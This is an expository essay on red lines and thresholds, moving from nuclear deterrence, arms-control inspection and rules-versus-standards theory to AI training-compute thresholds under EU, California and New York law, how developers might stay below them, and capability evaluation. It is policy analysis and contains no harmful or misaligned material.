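Governments have no court that can reliably enforce limits on one another, so they often declare a red line, which is a limit backed by a threat. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes the challenger in a crisis as looking for gaps in the other side's red lines and taking as much as it can without openly firing on anyone. The Berlin blockade, one of his two main cases, shows both sides doing this. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking. The Western powers flew in supplies, and Soviet forces could have stopped the planes only by shooting at them.

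A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes, betting the other will put up with it. Altman collected every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that states gained land this way far more often than by threatening a neighbour into giving it up. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many grey areas there were, and states may want disputed places for other reasons. The consequences are better evidence. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) counts 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war.

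According to Altman, a red line invites a fait accompli when it is imprecise, incomplete, arbitrary or impossible to verify. Nuclear history has examples of each. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks about buying American fighter jets, its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. India had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian-supplied reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful.

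A rule that blocks only one route to a capability leaves others open. In the 1970s the United States pressed its partners hard to stay out of reprocessing. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant, and France later backed out of selling one to Pakistan. Pakistan then made its bomb material by enriching uranium. South Korea also depended much more on American protection, so the gap in the rule only partly explains why Pakistan built a bomb and South Korea did not. Carnegie Endowment (2012) similarly criticised the Obama administration for singling out enrichment above 90 percent as the decisive sign of an Iranian bomb, which gave the impression that it would tolerate work on designing and testing a warhead.

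Nothing special happens at an arbitrary line. Uranium enriched to 20.1 percent is hardly more dangerous than uranium enriched to 19.9 percent, so punishing a small breach looks excessive, and so does punishing the next one. *Salami Tactics* (2021) applies its title phrase to the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence. Few states since 1918 have taken a neighbour's land piece by piece, but technical limits may be easier to erode because each step is smaller and requires no troop movements. Iran's gradual breaches of the nuclear deal after 2019 followed this pattern, though Iran made them openly.

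The choice of line for Iran shows how hard it is to avoid all four weaknesses. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's line against an Iranian nuclear weapon with Netanyahu's line against a weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's position treats a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as essentially a bomb. His line comes earlier and is easier for inspectors to check, but it counts a country as over the line while it still has to build a device. A line at the first nuclear test would be the clearest, since seismometers around the world would record it, but by then T is zero and it is too late to prevent a weapon.

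Some officials deliberately leave the line vague. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes President Biden's envoy, Robert Malley, who said the United States would not sit idly by if Iran got "too close for comfort". A government can't aim to stop just short of a line like that, but it also can't be sure how to comply. It seems safer to be vague about the punishment than about the demand. In Morgan, Bapat and Krustev's data on economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, threats with specific demands succeeded more often than vague ones, though this may be because governments make clearer demands when they expect to win.

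Altman calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, such as the small Western garrison in Berlin, which the Soviet Union could not have removed without attacking it. Resident inspectors work similarly, because expelling them is an unmistakable public act. But North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002, and nobody stopped it from building a bomb. A tripwire shortens D but has little effect on R unless a response is ready. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to the emphasis on where to draw the line, arguing that American debates about both the Soviet Union and Iran concentrated on things people could count and neglected what the other side wanted.

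### What inspection gives away

Faster detection usually means letting inspectors in, and inspectors see more than they came for. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a model of a state that might arm in secret and a rival that rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the rival can offer as a reward, G is the gain from succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

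With invented values of S = 10, G = 40, k = 2 and λ = 0.2, monitoring has to detect at least half of all unsuccessful attempts. Raising λ alone to 0.25 increases this to 73 percent. So others have to watch a party more closely as it gets nearer to finishing. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much less to a rival that expects a hundred.

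Information that reassures a rival may also help it attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. He also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspections. In captured recordings, his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq had no banned weapons when the United States invaded, but American officials had taken its resistance to inspections as a sign that it was hiding them.

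Coe and Vaynman argue that the war would not have happened if inspection had carried no such risk. One case cannot establish that, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever inspectors found. But the trade-off also appears elsewhere. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped believing that Britain could defend it. In the early 1980s, American officials proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, but eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

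How much an inspector learns depends on the technology. Nuclear plants need close inspection because of their military potential, but they are largely separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. An inspector who sees everything in a nuclear plant therefore learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection would show Moscow they were not building a bomb.

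Spacecraft are much harder to restrict, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and armies and companies rely on satellites for many things. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. The Soviet side wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might expose sensitive information. Bad relations also hurt the talks, but in June 1979 the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were easier to tell apart from civilian rockets.

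Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection gave away nothing useful, the two sides could always find a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. This seems to contradict the breakout condition. But without a deal the fast side would arm anyway, so the slow side loses nothing by agreeing, and both save money while the deal lasts. A line that can't stop a breakout may therefore still be worth having. This assumes that the slow side keeps its defences. If it scraps them because it trusts the line, it will be worse off when the other side breaks out.

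### Rules that look past the line

Limits on precursors and capacity lower s and c directly, but they also restrict everyone who wants the precursor for harmless purposes. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme option from between the wars, a ban on manufacturing any motor vehicles. It would have slowed the creation of mechanised armies and made cheating obvious, but it would also have eliminated the car industry. A limit on enrichment plants is much less of a burden for most countries, since they can buy reactor fuel abroad.

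A purpose test allows the precursor unless the party wants it for the wrong reason. The standard American example comes from tax law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She set up a new company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it days later, following the wording of a provision on corporate reorganisations. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose.

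Gregory's company existed for less than a week, so its purpose was easy to see. The purpose of a nuclear programme is harder to see, because it lasts for decades and has many supporters with different aims. Christopher Way and Philipp Bleek have each compiled a widely used list of countries that sought nuclear weapons, and they disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued them or only explored the idea. An inspector is unlikely to settle in time a question that scholars can't settle years later. A hedging government may also have no plan for an inspector to discover, because it has not yet decided whether to build a weapon.

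Testing whether a product is readily convertible avoids the question of motive. This test sets a minimum for T itself, however the work is divided, as the Supreme Court did for some gun kits in *VanDerStok*. It is hard to decide whose capacity to assume, because a novice with a drill and a state with a missile industry have very different values of c. A product that is hard to convert today may also become easy to convert once better tools go on sale.

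When a party divides the work into innocent-looking steps, a court can treat them as one. American tax courts do this under the step-transaction doctrine. The strictest of its three versions joins the steps only if the party had a binding commitment to take the later ones when it took the first. That version would never apply to a hedging state, which takes care not to commit itself. A looser version joins steps that the party intended from the start to lead to one result, but this requires proof of intent.

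The interdependence test suits staged acquisition best. A court applying it asks whether the early steps would have made sense without the later ones. The liners that Japan began in 1939 had provision for aircraft lifts, which a passenger ship does not need, so a court could treat the liner and the later carrier as one project. Enriching uranium to 60 percent would probably fail the test in a country with no reactor that uses it, but enriching it to 3.67 percent would pass, despite the enrichment work already done, because power reactors run on uranium at that level.

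Regulators can also keep a simple numerical threshold and change it when people design around it. How well this works depends on how quickly they act. Nvidia lawfully sold its A800 chip in China for about a year before the Commerce Department closed the gap. But changing a threshold often may also do harm. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that constantly shifting the line gravely damages the credibility of the governments that set it. That argument applies most strongly to threats, because a regulator can enforce a new threshold the day it is published.

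Graduated duties reduce the reward for stopping short. Suppose that duties costing €1 million a year all begin when a firm hires its fiftieth employee. A firm that stays at 49 saves the whole million. If the duties instead grew by €20,000 with each employee from the thirtieth to the seventy-ninth, staying at 49 would save only €20,000. Early duties to report can also shorten D, because officials learn who is approaching the danger point. IAEA safeguards work partly like this, since they apply to nuclear material long before it is fit for a bomb. But the last prohibition still has to start somewhere, and a party that wants the option of a bomb will still want it when the earlier duties are phased in.

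### What rules and standards cost

Most of these remedies replace a number with somebody's judgement. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle a rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, in advance. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court supplies much of the content after the driver has acted.

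Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so the better choice depends on how often the law will be applied. Suppose a detailed rule costs €1 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases. Standards also cost more for the people subject to them, because predicting what a court will think reasonable takes more legal advice than reading a number. Those who can't afford advice have to guess, and may become too cautious or too careless.

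Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so replacing a number with the word "reasonable" does not guarantee a better fit. The six remedies differ in who bears the cost:

| Remedy | Certainty | Fairness | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on precursors and capacity | High | Harmless users lose too | Inspectors need access to civilian industry |
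| Purpose test | Low | Spares honest users if the evidence is good | Slow, and depends on proof of motive |
| Ready convertibility | Medium | Treats equally convertible products alike | Needs technical testing |
| Adding steps together | Medium | May join steps that were really separate | Needs records covering years |
| Power to move the line | High now, low for next year | Can ruin investments made in good faith | Cheap in each case, but open to lobbying |
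| Graduated duties | High | Similar parties bear similar burdens | Officials must monitor many more parties |

By Kaplow's reasoning, cash deposits need a numerical threshold because banks handle millions of them, while elaborate tax schemes may be rare enough for courts to judge case by case. Lawmakers can also combine a threshold with a broader standard, as they did when they added a ban on structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid reports, to the cash reporting threshold. Most depositors can follow the threshold without having to think about the standard.

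A simple line between rivals may be worth keeping even if it is slightly misplaced. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards would seem to support using standards for rare and varied cases such as nuclear programmes, but it assumes a court whose decision ends the argument. Governments can go on disagreeing for years, as they did over the design of Iran's missiles. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped the theory of deterrence, pointed out that "no gas" is an easier limit for enemies to observe than "some gas", because nobody has to work out how much is allowed.

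There is also a good case for leaving many domestic thresholds as they are. A published number lets firms plan, treats competitors equally and makes it harder for officials to favour friends. These benefits justify some crowding just below the threshold, which may even be a sign that the threshold is working. Nvidia brought the H20 under the 2023 chip limits only by giving up most of the H100's processing power. A purpose test would have added little except doubt about which weaker chips were legal.

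A bright line is safest without supporting rules when the last step across it is slow and easy to see. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. So the Washington treaty could limit them without inspectors, and the great powers built far fewer battleships for over a decade.

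## Training-compute thresholds in law

An AI model is much easier to hide than a battleship because a company can train one in a few months inside a data centre. Outsiders usually learn how many operations the training used only if the company tells them. Laws that set training-compute thresholds therefore depend on the developer's own figures, and much of the legal detail concerns which operations the developer has to count.

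### The lines in force

In practice, the EU AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, and its developer has heavier duties. The lower figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce this part of the Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

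Two American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. In both states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

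| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25 | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None | A report on each new model, incident reports |
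| California SB 53, large developers | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety protocols, incident reports |

The revenue test gives companies a second threshold to stay below, one unrelated to a model's capabilities. Suppose a start-up earns $450 million in 2026 and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 2027. Even if its revenue passes $3 billion in 2027, it would not count as a large developer that year, and the heavier duties would begin only in January 2028. The test does count affiliates' revenue, so the start-up could not avoid those duties by dividing its revenue among subsidiaries.

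New York originally based its test on spending. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the test covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. This would have included a well-funded laboratory with no sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the switch to a revenue test narrows the group of developers with additional duties.

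New York also dropped a clause against avoidance. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment removed that clause, Cooley reports.

How much this matters depends on who distils the model. A company that trained the teacher model became a frontier developer and remains one even if it sells only the smaller model, but a rival that distils someone else's model now falls outside the Act unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

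California legislators had already removed a broader rule from SB 1047 before they passed the bill, which the governor later vetoed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes a May 2024 draft that would also have covered a model trained with less compute if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. This rule would have accounted for better algorithms, but developers would have had to guess how a regulator would measure performance.

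### Adding up the compute

The EU counts cumulative compute. An explanatory passage in the Act, Recital 111, includes everything meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. Take a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for later training and 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data:

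8 × 10^24 + 1.5 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25

The model's total training compute exceeds the threshold, although pre-training, the largest stage, reached only 80 percent of it. A company that counted only its largest training run would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The same recipe at ten times the scale might stay below California's 10^26 threshold. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but it does not mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that the compute used to generate the data doesn't count, which would put its total at 9.5 × 10^25. A regulator could reply that generating the data was part of training. A court or the legislature would have to settle the question.

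Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used for distillation, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If a company uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a teacher model and 2 × 10^24 to distill a student from it, the student's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold.

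This rule addresses a manoeuvre that Pistillo and Villalobos described before the guidelines appeared. A developer trains an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. The rule is harder to apply when the teacher belongs to someone else. A developer that trains on the outputs of a rival's closed model may not know how much compute the rival used, and officials may never learn whose outputs the developer trained on.

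The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will cross. Early notice is possible because companies allocate compute well before a large training run. But two weeks is long compared with the time needed to cross the threshold from just below it. A developer that has stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 operations needs another 5 × 10^23, which ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would finish in about 14 hours. This matters little when the threshold only triggers duties, since they still apply to the finished model, but it would matter a great deal under a treaty that capped training.

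A developer whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission rejects this argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the developer gains no time by arguing.

### Building on another company's model

Many firms adapt a model that another company trained. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, and more than 80,000 of those were modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most modifications use less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The Commission did not want to regulate every firm that adapts a model, so its guidelines treat such a firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's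 training compute.

Suppose a firm uses 6 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 2 × 10^25. That is 30 percent of the original compute, below the one-third threshold of 6.67 × 10^24. Training and modification together used 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the systemic-risk threshold. The original developer still has duties for the original model, but the firm that changed it does not have to evaluate the modified model.

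The allowance grows with the original model's training compute. A firm that starts from a model trained with 10^26 operations could add 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold for a new model, and still stay below one third of the original compute. The FAQ also has no rule for a chain of modifiers who each add 30 percent to the previous model's compute. A court might treat the chain as one modification if it looked at the combined effect, as American tax courts do under the step-transaction doctrine.

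Modifiers often cannot find out the original model's training compute. Developers have to give the figure to the authorities on request, but the FAQ does not list it among the information they must give firms that build on their models. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes. The firm in the example would be well over that threshold. Two firms doing identical work can therefore have different duties because one knows more about the model it started from.

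One third is a generous allowance. Pistillo and Villalobos tried to work out how much extra training makes a detectable difference, using a simple scaling law in which a model's prediction error L falls with compute C:

L₂ / L₁ = (C₂ / C₁)^(−0.15)

In the experiments they relied on, the error varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they looked for a fall of 2 percent. That requires C₂ / C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, which is 14.4 percent more compute. They rounded this up and recommended that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. By the same formula, the firm that added 30 percent more compute would reduce the error by about 3.9 percent, nearly twice the fall they looked for.

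The formula assumes that the extra training resembles the original training. Training aimed at one subject can improve a model much more on that subject, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that sharply improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. No threshold set as a percentage of compute will catch that kind of training. But the one-third figure is only an indicator. Slaughter and May notes that the test in principle is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could pursue a modifier that stayed under a third but produced a much more dangerous model.

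### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 if it finds that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act's criteria include benchmark results and the number of users as well as compute. Like the rules Congress chose for cash deposits, the Act combines a number with a broader standard, so a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 can't be certain of avoiding designation.

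One weakness of the power is that it compares a model with the best ones available. As the leading models improve, a model can be quite capable in absolute terms and still be well behind them. A developer could deliberately stay a generation behind and argue that its model has no "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match the frontier. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because a rival has released a better model.

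The European Commission mentions no designated model in its FAQ, and developers have little basis for predicting who might be designated. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and deprioritized further work on the systemic-risk criteria.

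The lower tier helps the Commission find candidates, including companies just under 10^25, because developers of general-purpose models must record how much compute they used and hand over the documentation on request. Open-source developers can skip the technical documentation if they give the model away and publish its parameters, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. For them, crossing 10^25 brings in both sets of duties at once, so they probably have the most to gain by stopping short.

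Specialised models can fall outside the rules however much compute is used to train them. The European Commission's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations only to predict weather or physical systems, which is not general-purpose even though it exceeds the 10^23 threshold. The systemic-risk tier covers only general-purpose models, so by the same reasoning a model built solely to design molecules would probably fall outside it even above 10^25. Some specialised models are dangerous, even if their developers are not trying to avoid the rules.

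### How ability can rise without counted compute

A full count of training operations still leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Better algorithms are the most general example. They help every developer, so they weaken a fixed compute threshold even if no one tries to avoid it.

Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that a developer could use to stay below a compute threshold, such as reusing an earlier model. They estimate that distillation and two related methods can reduce the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of about ten. The savings they cite vary widely. In one experiment the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5, while one small model used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. They also infer compute savings partly from reductions in model size, but a smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally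 less compute to train. The factor of ten is best read as an upper range for favourable cases.

They propose two remedies. The rules could cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, which is close to what the Commission later adopted. Alternatively, the threshold for reused models could be ten times lower, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The second remedy doesn't require knowing the teacher's compute, but it would treat even a poor distilled model as if distillation had given it the full factor of ten.

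Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Published savings in training compute range from 20 to 76 percent. The highest figure is for an image classifier, and the same research found savings of 39 and 60 percent for two small language models. With a 60 percent saving, an expanded model that used 9 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained from scratch with 2.25 × 10^25. The models in those experiments were far smaller than those near the legal threshold, so the savings may not carry over. The EU would count the compute used for both the original training and the expansion, but would not adjust the total for the compute saved.

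The largest gap concerns inference, the computation that a finished model performs when someone uses it. A model can use more of it to write out a longer chain of reasoning, or to produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 9 × 10^26. The gains then level off in most subjects, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This is probably because a program can often check the answers in those subjects and pick out a correct one.

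The inference that customers pay for does not count towards the thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. SB 53's list of what to count does not mention it either. The training that teaches a model to reason at length does count, and in the EU so does inference used to make synthetic data.

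Cost limits the use of this gap. If an answer costs one cent, a thousandfold increase raises that to ten dollars, and a company with millions of customers can't run its ordinary service at that price. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that avoiding a threshold this way may not make business sense. But a government laboratory, or a criminal who needs one good answer, may be willing to pay ten dollars or even ten thousand. The developer can then sell a model that falls below the threshold and leave the last step to the buyer, as the makers of gun kits did.

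They recommend converting extra inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. This would be hard to apply, because the developer often doesn't control how long a customer runs the model, and the conversion rate differs between tasks. Ansari would regulate inference directly and assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use, but none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to hide what it is doing.

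Training spread across many devices or operators can also be difficult for anyone to measure, as Yew and colleagues point out.

### Has anyone stayed below on purpose?

There is no good public evidence on whether developers are keeping models below the threshold. Yew and colleagues expect some to stay under 10^25 FLOP, and the techniques above would let them do so with a modest loss of ability. The best test would be to check whether models cluster just below the threshold, but nobody appears to have published one.

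Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has the most useful data. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used it to forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds. They projected how much compute the world would spend on AI and divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. These are their median forecasts for the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

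| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025 Epoch AI counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP, including six released in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but inside the interval. The count is now twenty months old, so it can't confirm the forecast for 2026. Not all of these models fall under the Act, since some are available only in China and others predate the rules.

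These totals are weak evidence of whether developers are avoiding the threshold, because they count models above the line and bunching would appear just below it. Very few models would fall just below it even without avoidance. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, and their method spreads models roughly evenly across each factor of ten in size. The range from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 is about a tenth of that span, so it should contain one or two new models a year if no developer is avoiding the threshold. Four or more would appear by chance in about 6 percent of years. Bunching among French firms at 49 employees is visible because hundreds of firms are that size.

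The compute figures are also too rough to show whether a company stopped just below a threshold. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from what the companies disclose. Epoch AI found at least 201 models above the lower European line of 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. If estimates around 10^25 are similarly uncertain, a model that a company deliberately stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 could easily appear in the data at 7 × 10^24 or 1.4 × 10^25.

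The leading American companies compete with models far above the European threshold and would give up too much by staying below it. A smaller developer, especially one that gives its models away, could more plausibly decide that the last few percent of training isn't worth the extra duties. It would also have an ordinary explanation for stopping there, since a limited budget would force it to stop at some point.

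### The dispute over raising the European line

EU legislators agreed on a compute threshold of 10^25 in late 2023, when only a handful of models exceeded it. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and the Act requires it to do so when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July. Its opening recitals concern simpler compliance and do not mention the compute threshold. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the current figure.

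Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, this would exempt 53 of the 77 models above the present threshold. Officials could then concentrate on the remaining 24, and European companies well behind the frontier would no longer have duties meant for its leaders.

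The case against raising the threshold is that the models this would exempt are not becoming any less capable. Better algorithms allow a developer to do more with 10^25 operations now than in 2023, which is an argument for lowering the threshold if the concern is a fixed danger. Much of the dispute comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the most advanced models. People who take that definition literally will want the threshold to follow the frontier, while those worried about biological weapons will want it to stay near the level at which models become useful for making them, even if the frontier moves.

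Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. But a developer could avoid it by waiting. The compute used for leading models has grown four to five times a year, and at that pace a model the size of today's largest would fall below the threshold in about a year and a half. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because one competitor's very large training run would raise the threshold for everyone.

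### Enforcement and the case for a first filter

Until August 2026, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models. It can now fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, evaluate their models, and restrict access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act's 7 percent maximum applies to practices it forbids outright. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

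The Commission has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, critics were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Both companies are far above the threshold, so those requests don't show how the Commission would treat a developer just below it.

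Ansari finds that the EU, American and British regimes he studied all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical means of verifying it. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders about this in November 2026, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Without such checks, regulators can't tell a developer that evades the threshold, by reporting 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP after using 1.2 × 10^25, from one that stopped below it.

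Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the criticisms but say the thresholds were never meant to measure danger. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable approach at present. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that training a leading model always takes a great deal of compute, and that the cost keeps universities and small firms out of scope. On this view, a threshold should identify models for closer scrutiny, and lawmakers should update it as the technology changes.

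Using the compute threshold as a filter for closer scrutiny is a good answer to the complaint that some models above it are harmless, because the scrutiny can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter misses. The EU can address those through designation and its lower tier. California and New York have no comparable power over a model below 10^26, so a developer there can rely on the threshold with much more confidence.

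Even in those states, a developer that stayed below a compute threshold could be liable if its model caused harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat training compute as one indication of whether harm was foreseeable. A company that trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under SB 53, but an injured person's lawyer could use that figure to argue that the company should have tested the model.

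## Measuring how close a model is to a capability threshold

Someone has to turn a written description of an ability into a test before anyone can tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### From a sentence to a score

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds severe expected harm. Uplift means help that lets those actors do more than they could without generative AI.

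Testers begin with a threat scenario that describes who the attackers are, what they already know and where they would fail without help. They usually can't test the harmful act itself, so they choose stand-in tasks for the difficult steps, such as questions about laboratory technique or an exercise on a simulated computer network. In the next step, called elicitation, they try better instructions, software tools, more computing time and perhaps further training. They score the results, and somebody then judges whether the score means that the model has reached the threshold. No formula converts a pass rate into expected harm, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

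### Thirty tasks out of a hundred

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, a company has set an alert at 35 percent, and its model passes 30. If the tasks are a fair sample of all the tasks that matter, the standard error of the pass rate is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046

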